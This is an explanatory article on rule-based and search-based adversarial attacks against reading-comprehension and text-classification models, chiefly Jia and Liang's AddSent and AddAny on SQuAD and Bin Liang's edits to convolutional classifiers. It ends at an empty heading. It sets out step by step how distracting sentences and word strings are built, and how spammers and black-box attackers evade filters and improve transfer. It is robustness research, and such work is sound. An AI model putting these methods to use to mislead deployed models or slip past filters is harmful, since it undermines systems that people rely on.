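# Rule-based word substitution and insertion attacks on reading comprehension and text classification models

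## The tasks, the models and the idea of an adversarial test

Word substitution and insertion attacks are small, deliberate edits to a text that make a trained language model give a wrong answer where a human reader would still give the right one. The attacker replaces a few words, adds a phrase or sentence, or deletes a word, mostly by following hand-written rules. Researchers use these edits to find out what a model relies on to score well on a test, and spammers use them to get past filters.

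Two papers from 2017 applied these edits to the neural networks that then led the field. In April, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that inserting, altering and removing influential phrases could change the category a network assigned to a text. In July, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that question-answering models could be misled by adding a sentence that resembles the question without answering it. The Liang of the first paper is Bin Liang, who worked at Renmin University of China in Beijing, and the Liang of the second is Percy Liang, who worked at Stanford.

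### Reading comprehension and the F1 score

In extractive reading comprehension, a model receives a paragraph and a question and must pick out the part of the paragraph that answers the question. Jia and Liang used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD*, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 top-ranked articles of English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph, 107,785 in all, and to highlight each answer in the text. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

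Any span could be the answer, because the model gets no list of choices. Jia and Liang focused on neural models that assign probabilities to candidate answers by scoring where each one starts and ends.

Rajpurkar and colleagues asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste, because a question that repeats the wording of its answer sentence is too easy. Even so, a fairly simple statistical model using features such as shared words and grammatical links picked the right sentence 79.3 percent of the time. Of 192 questions the team checked by hand, only 13.6 percent required combining several sentences. Choosing the sentence most similar to the question therefore often works on SQuAD, and distracting sentences are designed to exploit that strategy.

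Because an answer can be partly right, SQuAD uses the F1 score. The scorer ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and treats the predicted answer and the correct one as unordered bags of words. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer. Recall $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

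$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Broncos" and the model returns "Denver Broncos". One of the two returned words is correct, so precision is 1/2. The correct answer's only word was returned, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match, a stricter score, would be zero. When several people have answered the same question, the scorer uses the answer that gives the prediction its highest score. It then averages the scores over all questions, and papers usually report the result out of 100.

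The human score comes from the same formula. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and graded it against the others, which gave 86.8 on the first version of the test set. Most of the shortfall came from people including more or fewer words in the same answer ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), so it is a poor measure of how often people misunderstand. The usual figure for version 1.1 of the dataset is higher, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives it as 91.221.

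Models quickly approached the human score. The simple statistical model of 2016 scored 51.0. By November of that year, the strongest published system scored 77.8, according to *NewsQA* (2016). Jia and Liang reported that the best model in mid-2017 scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for humans, but they doubted that the model's score reflected anything like understanding.

### Two networks that classify text

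Text classification means assigning each document to one of a fixed set of categories. Bin Liang and colleagues attacked two text classifiers, one working on characters and one on words. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors, called filters, along the input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position.

The character network comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). It turns each character into a list of 70 numbers, one for each symbol in its alphabet, with a 1 for the matching symbol and 0 for the rest. It takes in up to 1,014 characters, passes them through six layers of filters and three further layers, and outputs a confidence for each class. The network has no dictionary, so it processes words only as patterns of spelling. Bin Liang's group used the version trained on DBpedia,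 a collection of titles and abstracts from Wikipedia in 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. The collection has 560,000 texts for training and 70,000 for testing.

On DBpedia, all the character networks that Zhang and colleagues trained misclassified fewer than 2 percent of the test texts. A much older method, which only counts short sequences of words, did slightly better, with an error rate of 1.31 percent. Certain phrases are therefore nearly enough to identify a text's class in this dataset, and a classifier can score very well with little reading comprehension.

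The word network comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). It represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, learned beforehand from 100 billion words of Google News so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Filters then cover windows of three, four or five words. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the text, and a last layer turns these maxima into probabilities. The versions with pre-trained vectors correctly classified about 81 percent of one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. Keeping only the maximum matters here because one phrase that strongly activates a filter can greatly influence the result, wherever it appears in the text.

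Words with opposite meanings occur in the same contexts, so their word vectors lie close together. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" until further training on reviews separated them. The problem remains, and *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates it with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". A rule that replaces a word with its nearest neighbour may therefore reverse the meaning of the sentence. This hinders an attacker who wants synonyms but helps one who wants a sentence with a different meaning.

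### Gradients and adversarial images

Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss (or cost), which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. One can run the same calculation on the input while holding the weights fixed. This gives a value for each pixel, or for each number that represents a character or a word. The sign of the value shows which way to change that element to raise the loss, and its size shows how much the element matters to the current prediction, at least for small changes.

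Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a wrong label they had chosen. They found one for every image they tried, usually too small to see, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of these also fooled networks with a different structure or different training images. Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51 percent of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while much fainter targeted changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

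A cheaper recipe came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, the same size for every pixel, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $J$ the loss and $\eta$ the change to the image. A step $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store, was enough to make the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the small steps can change its output by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and steps of 0.007, the output changes by 7, although no single pixel has visibly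 changed. They compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a Potemkin village, because such classifiers do well on ordinary data but fail on unusual points.

The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

### Why the method does not carry over to words

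An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can only keep a word or turn it into something else. Bin Liang and colleagues still tried the fast gradient sign method on text, using a one-line description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The character-level network's answer changed from Means of Transportation to Company, but the sentence now contained strings like "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". When they altered only the few characters with the largest gradients, they got "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea", and readers would still notice the changes. They therefore used the gradient only to find where the network was vulnerable, and wrote rules for making edits that a person could read.

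Readable edits to a text tend to change its meaning. The closest equivalent to an invisible change of pixels would be a paraphrase, but Jia and Liang judged that programs could not yet paraphrase reliably enough, so they used edits that do change the meaning. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but report different events, and a model may treat them as the same. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, in which a model fails to change its interpretation when an edit has changed the meaning. Image classifiers show the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which the answer changes although the meaning has not. The attack on text classifiers is closer to the image case, since a human reader is meant to still recognize an edited description of a company as a description of a company.

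Spammers were editing words to get past classifiers years before this research. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their test set. It missed 408 when the simulated spammer could replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered complete knowledge unrealistic, so their attacker sends test messages and watches which ones the filter blocks.

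### Accuracy with an adversary in the test

An ordinary test averages a model's scores over examples that nobody has tampered with. Write $f$ for the model and $D_{\text{test}}$ for the test set, whose members each consist of a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Let $v$ be the F1 score of the model's answer on one example. The standard accuracy, as Jia and Liang define it, is

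$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big((p,q,a),f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and in some cases the model as well, and returns an altered example $(p',q',a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the same average with the altered example in place of the original:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

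If a model answers a question perfectly but gets it entirely wrong after the adversary edits the paragraph, that question adds 1 to the first sum and 0 to the second. The second figure depends on both the model and the adversary, so a model that scores well against one adversary may score very poorly against another.

Jia and Liang set two requirements for the altered example, so that the figure is meaningful. It must be valid, meaning that a human would still judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. Otherwise an adversary could lower the model's score by deleting the answer from the paragraph. The example must also be close to the original. They don't define closeness in general, but in their own attacks it means keeping the whole paragraph and adding to it.

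Bin Liang and colleagues set a similar requirement that is stricter in one respect. People must still be able to classify the altered text without much effort, and they should also not notice the changes. Their example is a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still promote the product. An extra sentence at the end of a paragraph looks clumsy by that standard. In the published version of *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2018), Bin Liang and colleagues object that Jia and Liang's sentences tend not to fit the paragraphs they join. This is a serious problem for a spammer, but it matters much less in a comprehension test, where a reader may notice the added sentence as long as it does not change the right answer.

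Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. White-box access means access to the model's internals, including its gradients, and Dalvi and colleagues imagined a spammer with the equivalent. Black-box access means that the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as in Lowd and Meek. Black-box attacks vary widely in how much information they need. Bin Liang's group used both kinds of access, and their black-box method still relies on the training texts and the confidence the classifier reports for each prediction. AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, needs only the model's answers on a handful of candidate paragraphs.

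## How AddSent turns a question into a distracting sentence

AddSent adds one sentence $s$ to the end of the paragraph $p$ and leaves the rest of the paragraph, the question $q$ and the correct answer $a$ unchanged. Jia and Liang write the altered example as $(p+s, q, a)$ and call $s$ compatible if it does not contradict $a$. Since nothing else changes, the altered example is valid exactly when $s$ is compatible. The hard part is writing a sentence that looks like it answers the question but doesn't.

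In an example from a talk by Jia and Liang, the question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?", and the answer in the paragraph is 1700. They turned the question into a statement with a wrong year, "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after the year 1675", which would attract a model that looks for matching words. They also changed "new" to "old" and "Huguenot" to "Acadian", so that the added sentence is about different colonists and the correct answer is still 1700. Without these changes, the paragraph would contain two conflicting answers, and nobody could fairly mark 1675 as wrong. BiDAF Ensemble, a question-answering system from 2016 that combines several networks, answered 1675 when given the altered paragraph.

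AddSent's swaps must change the question's meaning, whereas many attacks that replace words look for synonyms. If a swap kept the meaning, the new sentence would answer the original question and contradict the paragraph, which would ruin the example. AddSent makes the swaps only in a copy of the question, which becomes the new sentence. The model still receives the original question and every word of the original paragraph.

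Jia and Liang added a sentence rather than editing the existing text for two reasons. Replacing "the numbers declined" with "the amount decreased" in the Huguenot paragraph would test whether the model still finds the answer, but it is hard to find many edits of this kind to try. The original paragraph also may contain no other plausible answer for the model to pick, while an added sentence supplies a wrong one.

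### Step 1: changing the question

The program first replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms from WordNet. Named entities (such as people, places and organizations) and numbers seldom have antonyms, so Jia and Liang replace them with nearby words in GloVe, a set of word vectors like those described above. They use vectors with 100 numbers per word, learned from Wikipedia, and measure nearness by straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

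The replacement should also have the same part of speech, so that a noun takes the place of a noun. CoreNLP, a Stanford toolkit for analysing sentences, predicts the part of speech $\hat{t}(w)$ of the original word $w$ in the question. For each candidate $u$, the program looks up $t(u)$, the part of speech that $u$ most often has in the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts that people have labelled by hand. If $g_w$ is the vector of $w$ and $N(w)$ is the set of its 100 nearest words, the replacement is

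$$w' = \underset{u \in N(w),\ t(u)=\hat{t}(w)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert g_u - g_w \rVert_2$$

The program searches the 100 neighbours for the closest word with the right part of speech. If there is none, it takes the closest word of any part of speech.

Jia and Liang's running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent replaces the named entity "ABC" with "NBC", a nearby word in the vector space, and the adjective "domestic" with its WordNet antonym, "foreign". The altered question, "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?", keeps five of the original seven words in their original order. A model that compares the two questions word by word will treat them as very similar, although they are about different companies and markets.

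Word vectors work well for choosing replacement names. Two broadcasters appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are close together, but they are different companies. When one replaces the other, the sentence still sounds natural but is about a different company.

If this step changes no words, AddSent returns the original example. Combining an unchanged question with a wrong answer would produce the same kind of contradiction as in the first version of the Huguenot sentence.

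### Step 2: choosing a fake answer

The new sentence needs a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types, mostly from CoreNLP's named-entity and part-of-speech labels, plus a few of their own, such as abbreviations. They picked one fake answer for each type by hand. The program identifies the type of the correct answer and looks up the fake answer for that type, so a person, for example, becomes "Jeff Dean". In the ABC example, CoreNLP labelled the correct answer as a proper noun but not as a named entity, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

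The fake answer's type matters because models may look for it. Jia and Liang cite an argument by Weissenborn and colleagues that many SQuAD questions can be answered with two simple heuristics, looking for words from the question and looking for an answer of the expected type. The distracting sentence satisfies both because it combines the altered question with a fake answer of that type.

The answer types are crude. In the "Central Park" example, the name of a park replaces the name of a part of a television company. Every question of a given type also gets the same fake answer. This doesn't matter if the model wasn't trained on the attack, but a model trained on such sentences can learn to reject "Jeff Dean" wherever the name appears.

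AddSent also requires the correct answer before it can choose a fake one. A researcher can take that answer from a labelled test set, but an outsider attacking a working system would have to find it first.

### Step 3: making a statement

The program then combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. It uses CoreNLP's constituency parse of the question, a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Jia and Liang wrote about 50 rules, each of which matches a certain tree shape and rearranges its parts.

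The ABC question matches a rule for questions that consist of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The rule turns such a question into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". With "Central Park" as the answer, the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

The sentence is grammatical but makes little sense. It still meets the requirement because it does not concern ABC or domestic distribution, so it cannot answer the question.

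Once the rules exist, these three steps need no human work and run quickly. According to the instructions published with Jia and Liang's code, finding the nearby words for SQuAD's whole training set takes about an hour, parsing the questions takes about another hour, and writing the sentences takes roughly seven minutes. The *MRC Sample Class* in TextFlint, a toolkit for altering test examples, borrows heavily from this code for its reading-comprehension edits.

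The first three steps use only the question and its answer, not the paragraph. This helps explain why the distracting sentence fits the paragraph loosely, which Bin Liang's group objected to.

### Step 4: correcting the sentence by hand

Fifty rules cannot cover every English question, and the parser also makes mistakes, so many raw sentences contain errors. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) gives an example with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose correct answer is Prague. Step 1 changes "Tesla" to "Tadakatsu" and "1880" to "1881", and step 2 supplies "Chicago". Step 3 then produces "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."

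The error comes from the word order of English questions, which can put "what city" at the front and leave its preposition, "to", after the verb. The program correctly turned "did move" into "moved", but it put the city directly after the verb instead of after "to". A person can immediately see that the sentence should be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

Jia and Liang hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to make these repairs. Five workers edit each raw sentence independently, which gives up to five versions. The slides of their talk show two other versions for this example, "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago". Three more workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible. If no version remains, AddSent again returns the original example.

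The workers sometimes did more than correct grammar. One question asks for the quarterback "who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII", meaning his age. The final distractor sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The new name, the new numbers and "Champ" come from the rules, but none of the steps would add "jersey number". Presumably a worker read 37 as a jersey number and rewrote the sentence to fit.

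AddSent is therefore only partly automatic. Its rules determine the content of the distractor sentence, but people choose the final wording and decide whether the sentence can be used.

### Why the sentence goes at the end

Jia and Liang call their decision to put the sentence at the end "somewhat arbitrary". They could also have put it at the beginning, but readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic. Putting it in the middle is riskier because it can separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. In the Tesla paragraph, for example, the first sentence says that two uncles paid for Tesla to leave for Prague, and the next begins "Unfortunately, he arrived too late to enroll". If the Tadakatsu sentence stood between them, "he" would seem to be Tadakatsu. This would change the meaning of the original text and might change the correct answers to some questions.

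AddSent puts the distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph, so no later sentence can refer back to the wrong person. But because the distractor is always last, a model trained on these paragraphs can learn to ignore the last sentence.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang set the two faults side by side:

| | Image classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Noise too faint to see | "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu", "1880" becomes "1881" |
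| Meaning | The same | Different |
| Model's mistake | Treats the two inputs as different | Treats the two inputs as the same |
| Fault | Oversensitivity | Overstability |

Replacing a word with a synonym can test a model for oversensitivity, which requires edits that preserve meaning, but not for overstability, which requires edits that change it.

AddSent tests whether a model notices an edit that changes a sentence's meaning. Here, the edit turned a sentence about Tesla in 1880 into one about Tadakatsu in 1881. The model treats the second sentence as if it were the first, in which case Chicago would be a reasonable answer. This can look like oversensitivity, because the model's answer changes from Prague to Chicago while the correct answer stays the same, but the model's mistake is missing the edit. The errors fit this explanation. In 96.6 percent of the cases where one of the four main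 models went from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence.

AddSent puts the altered words into the paragraph and keeps the original question, which still has a correct answer to score against. Giving the model the altered question could test for overstability more directly, and Jia points out that AddSent's first step already produces questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph. The Tesla paragraph doesn't mention where Tadakatsu went in 1881, so the right response would be that there is no answer. But every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so the dataset doesn't include that response.

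Jia also sees SQuAD's guarantee that an answer always exists as one root cause of the fault. With that guarantee, a model only has to find the span that seems most related to the question, without checking whether the text supports that answer. If a paragraph mentions only one city, for example, any question about a city is easy. A distractor sentence adds a second candidate, so the model has to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that nearly does. Jia compares the added sentences to minimal pairs in linguistics, in which two sentences differ in one small way that changes their meaning.

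A model can have both faults. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) ran separate experiments for each fault on three essay-scoring models and eight sets of essays. The tests for overstability covered facts, coherence and grammar, among other features.

Oversensitivity persists in recent language models. *perturber* (2026) presents a software library for making small edits to text and gives a handful of cases in which a typo, a confusable word or even a doubled space changed a model's answer. In each case, a separate language model had judged the original and edited texts equivalent in meaning. These few selected cases don't show how often this happens, but a user could easily make such edits by accident.

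### Choosing among the approved sentences

After the workers have finished, a question may have several approved distractor sentences. AddSent adds each one to the paragraph in turn, runs the model, and keeps the sentence that leads to the worst answer. If $S$ is the set of approved sentences and $v$ is the F1 score on one example, as before, the model's score for that question is

$$\min_{s \in S} v\big((p+s, q, a), f\big)$$

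Suppose the Tadakatsu sentence has four approved versions, and a model answers "Prague" with three of them and "Chicago" with the fourth. AddSent keeps the fourth, and the model scores 0. The model gets full marks only if it answers correctly with every version. Choosing the version takes at most five queries per question.

Jia and Liang also designed AddOneSent, an attack that adds one approved sentence at random, without using the model. In the example above, the model would have a three-in-four chance of full marks, so its expected score would be 0.75. AddSent and AddOneSent differ only in how they choose the sentence. If a model's answers were equally good whatever the wording of the added sentence, it would get the same score from both.

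AddOneSent doesn't need the model's training data either. It assumes only that existing models are overstable. Its random choice doesn't depend on the model, so every model gets the same paragraphs and scores are easier to compare. AddSent chooses the sentence separately for each model, which brings it closer to a worst case, but it searches only a few wordings of one statement.

Jia and Liang's sentences are available from the online data library Hugging Face, where each altered example is labeled with the worker who edited it. For the question "What day was the Super Bowl played on?", the distractor sentence is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991." AddSent queries the model only to make the final choice among the sentences, not to write them, though Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* describes it as an attack that never queries the model.

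Jia and Liang tested 1,000 questions, and the release has 3,560 entries for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. The entries seem to include each question once in its original form. If so, 787 questions received at least one approved sentence, with a little over three versions each on average, and about 213 received none. AddSent returns those 213 examples unaltered, and they still count towards the model's score. A model that scored 80 on them would gain about 17 points overall from questions without a distractor. The AddSent scores, which averaged 36.4 across sixteen models, would then understate how badly models did when a distractor was present.

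### Where the rules break

Jia and Liang checked 100 randomly chosen cases in which AddSent had fooled BiDAF Ensemble. In one of them, the added sentence contradicted the correct answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning almost unchanged.

This error comes from the same property that makes "ABC" and "NBC" a good pair. Rivals and near-synonyms both appear in similar contexts, so neither the distance between word vectors nor the part of speech can separate them. The three workers who filtered the sentences did not remove this one either.

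One error in 100 is a low rate, although a sample of this size cannot rule out a true rate of around 5 percent. If anything, the sample probably overstates the error rate. Sentences that really do offer another answer to the question are likely to change the model's answer, so they should be more common among the model's failures, from which the sample was drawn, than among AddSent's sentences in general.

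The check also revealed seven minor grammatical errors, none of which made a sentence hard to understand. One was in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." An absurd or false sentence like this can still be compatible, as long as it doesn't change the correct answer to the question.

A more serious limitation is that the rules can make only a few kinds of edit. In the same 100 cases, Jia and Liang found 75 with a changed name, 33 with an antonym and 17 with a changed number or date. Some sentences had more than one of these changes. Only seven had some other change, and workers had introduced all of those. For a question about the "Kalven Report", a worker wrote about "The statement Kalven cited". The question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" led to "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which no longer contains a fake answer, and the model answered "corruption".

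Jia and Liang acknowledged the narrow range a year later in *Know What You Don’t Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset with unanswerable questions. The paper describes the questions that the AddSent rules produce as "not very diverse". The researchers had asked people to write unanswerable questions instead, and they examined 100 of the results. Only 41 relied on antonyms or swapped names, numbers or dates. Others added or removed a negation, or set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. According to one paragraph, the broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with at least two premium channels, and the question asks what BSkyB gave away "for free unconditionally". The word "unconditionally" makes the question unanswerable. AddSent could not produce this edit because its rules replace words and never add a qualification.

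A model that resists AddSent may still fail on a distracting sentence that differs from the question in some other way. Looking back in 2020, Jia thought the method lacked a way to generate many different distracting sentences automatically.

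## How AddAny searches for distracting words

AddAny, Jia and Liang's other main attack, uses a search instead of the rules and crowdworkers that limit AddSent's edits. It adds ten words to the end of the paragraph, ignoring grammar, and changes them one at a time, each time keeping the word that moves the model furthest from the correct answer. It needs no parser, fake answers or crowdworkers, but it queries the model far more often than AddSent.

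*Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) gives an example of a string from this kind of search. The question asks which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre", and the correct answer is the Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre. After the search added "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main", the model answered "land main". Eight of the ten added words come from the question.

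The added words can lead a model to choose a wrong answer from the original paragraph. In one example from *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the question is about a quality of combustion that was absent from phlogiston theory, and the correct answer is "Air". The added string was "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent chief", with question marks counting as words. The model, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, answered "buoyancy", which appears in the original paragraph but not in the string.

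### The search, step by step

Trying every string is impossible. Jia and Liang took their common words from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts, and that list alone gives $10^{30}$ strings of ten words. AddAny uses local search instead, which starts somewhere at random and makes one small improvement after another:

1. Fill the ten positions with random common words.
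2. Go through the positions in random order. At each one, draw 20 random common words and add every word of the question to the list of candidates.
3. Try each candidate in that position, leaving the other nine words as they are, and run the model on the paragraph with the resulting string.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1 score.
5. Stop as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 score of zero, which means that it shares no words with the correct answer.

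An epoch is one pass through all ten positions. If three epochs don't produce a wrong answer, AddAny draws four more random starting strings and works on all five for up to three more epochs.

The expected F1 score in step 4 takes every possible answer into account, not only the one that the model returns. If the model gives the span $\hat{a}$ the probability $P(\hat{a} \mid p+s, q)$, then the quantity to minimize is

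$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p+s, q)\; F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

If a model asked where Tesla moved in 1880 gives "Prague" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among spans that share no words with it, the expected F1 score is 0.9. If a candidate word lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.8, the model still answers "Prague" and still has an actual F1 score of 1, but the expected score drops to 0.8. The search keeps that word and moves on to the next position. After enough of these steps, another span may become more probable than "Prague".

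If an attacker saw only the chosen answer, nearly every candidate would score 1, and the attacker couldn't tell a useful word from a useless one until the answer changed. Jia and Liang therefore assume that the model outputs its probabilities. Some of the twelve other models they tested with AddSent didn't output them, so they ran AddAny only on their four main models.

AddAny counts as a black-box attack because it uses only the model's outputs. But those outputs include probabilities, which the owner of a real system may well keep private, so Nizar and Kobren call the attack white-box.

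### What the search costs

For a ten-word question, each of the string's ten positions has up to 30 candidates, so an epoch takes up to 300 queries per string. The first three epochs work on one string and take up to 900 queries. The last three work on five strings and take up to 4,500. AddAny therefore takes up to 5,400 queries for one question, compared with at most five for AddSent.

Most searches should take less computation, since AddAny stops at the first success and a question may repeat words. But the total is still large, and Jia and Liang cited the slow searches as a reason for testing 1,000 questions instead of SQuAD's whole development set. They also couldn't run AddAny against people, who would have had to answer the same question thousands of times.

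### Scores on four models

The four main models are single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another neural network from 2016. These are their F1 scores on the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Original | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM Single | 71.4 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM Ensemble | 75.4 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF Single | 75.5 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF Ensemble | 80.0 | 2.7 | 52.6 |

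Jia and Liang report that AddAny lowered the average F1 score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent lowered it to 31.3. BiDAF Ensemble scored highest of the four on ordinary paragraphs and lowest under AddAny. AddAny lowered scores more partly because it can try thousands of strings per question, while AddSent tries only a handful of sentences.

AddAny also worked against the next generation of models. When Nizar and Kobren ran the search directly on BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions of BERT, its F1 score fell from 89.9 to 5.9. BERT-base scored about ten points higher than BiDAF Ensemble on ordinary paragraphs, but hardly any higher when the search targeted it directly.

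### AddCommon and the role of shared words

Jia and Liang used AddCommon to test whether AddSent and AddAny work only because they put words from the question into the added text. AddCommon runs the same search as AddAny but draws its candidates only from the list of common words, and it still lowered the average F1 score to 46.1.

AddAny lowered the models' scores by 69 points, while AddCommon, which doesn't draw on the question, lowered them by about 30. Using words from the question therefore accounts for more than half of AddAny's effect. The comparison is imperfect because the most frequent English words include "what", "was" and "the", so an AddCommon string can share a few words with the question by chance. AddCommon is also a weaker search, since it tries 20 candidates at each position instead of about 30.

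Model failures on AddCommon look more like oversensitivity than overstability, because a string of unrelated common words has no meaning that a model could mistake for an answer.

The ensembles scored 11 to 12 points higher than the single models under AddCommon, a much bigger gap than on the original paragraphs. One possible reason is that strings of common words exploit quirks of a particular network, and combining several networks reduces the effect of some of these quirks. But the ensembles had no consistent advantage under AddAny.

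### Strings found on one model, tried on another

AddAny's strings work poorly on models other than the one they were found against, as expected if the search mostly exploits quirks of its target. With the strings that Jia and Liang found against BiDAF Single, that model's F1 score was 4.8, while Match-LSTM Single scored 58.4, compared with 7.6 when the search targeted Match-LSTM Single itself. Across all twelve pairings of one model's strings with another model, the average score was about 51, which is still some 25 points below the original scores. Strings found against an ensemble did more damage to other models (an average score of 46) than strings found against a single network (56).

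Nizar and Kobren point to the stopping rule as one cause of poor transfer between models. AddAny stops as soon as the top answer is wrong, so a string may only just succeed, by exploiting a peculiarity of the model under attack. They examined this with an attacker who can't see the target model's probabilities. The attacker sends the target random paragraphs with nonsense questions, trains a copy on its answers, and runs AddAny on the copy. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, the strings reduced the copy's F1 score to 9.7 but the original's only to 68.3. Nizar and Kobren then changed the rule to continue the search until several of the copy's most probable answers were all wrong. The new strings reduced the original's F1 score to 42.4. An attacker can therefore overcome much of the transfer problem by searching for longer.

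Weak transfer also makes old strings a poor test of new models. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, gave the 2017 strings to three later models and scored them by exact match. BERT-Large fell from 82.5 to between 68.8 and 73.8, depending on which model the strings came from. RoBERTa-Large, a later refinement of BERT, fell from 85.8 to between 76.3 and 78.8, and the AddCommon strings lowered its score by less than three points. BERT-base scored only 5.9 when the search targeted it directly, which suggests that pre-trained models are more vulnerable to the attack than their scores on the old strings indicate, although that experiment used a smaller model and a different metric.

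### Whether the strings change the answer

AddAny has no step that prevents its strings from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang relied on the strings being gibberish, and they found no contradictions when they checked 100 randomly chosen cases in which AddAny had fooled BiDAF Ensemble. The true rate could still be around 3 percent, but it is probably low. To give another answer to the Tesla question, a string would have to contain something like "Tesla moved to" followed by a different city, and the search doesn't favour statements over nonsense.

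The strings are therefore at least as safe as AddSent's sentences in this respect, but they test models on stranger input. People seldom read a paragraph that ends in ten random words, and none of these models had trained on one. A failure under AddAny shows that a model is unreliable on such input, but it is weaker evidence than a failure under AddSent that the model misreads ordinary English.

### Phrases that work on any input

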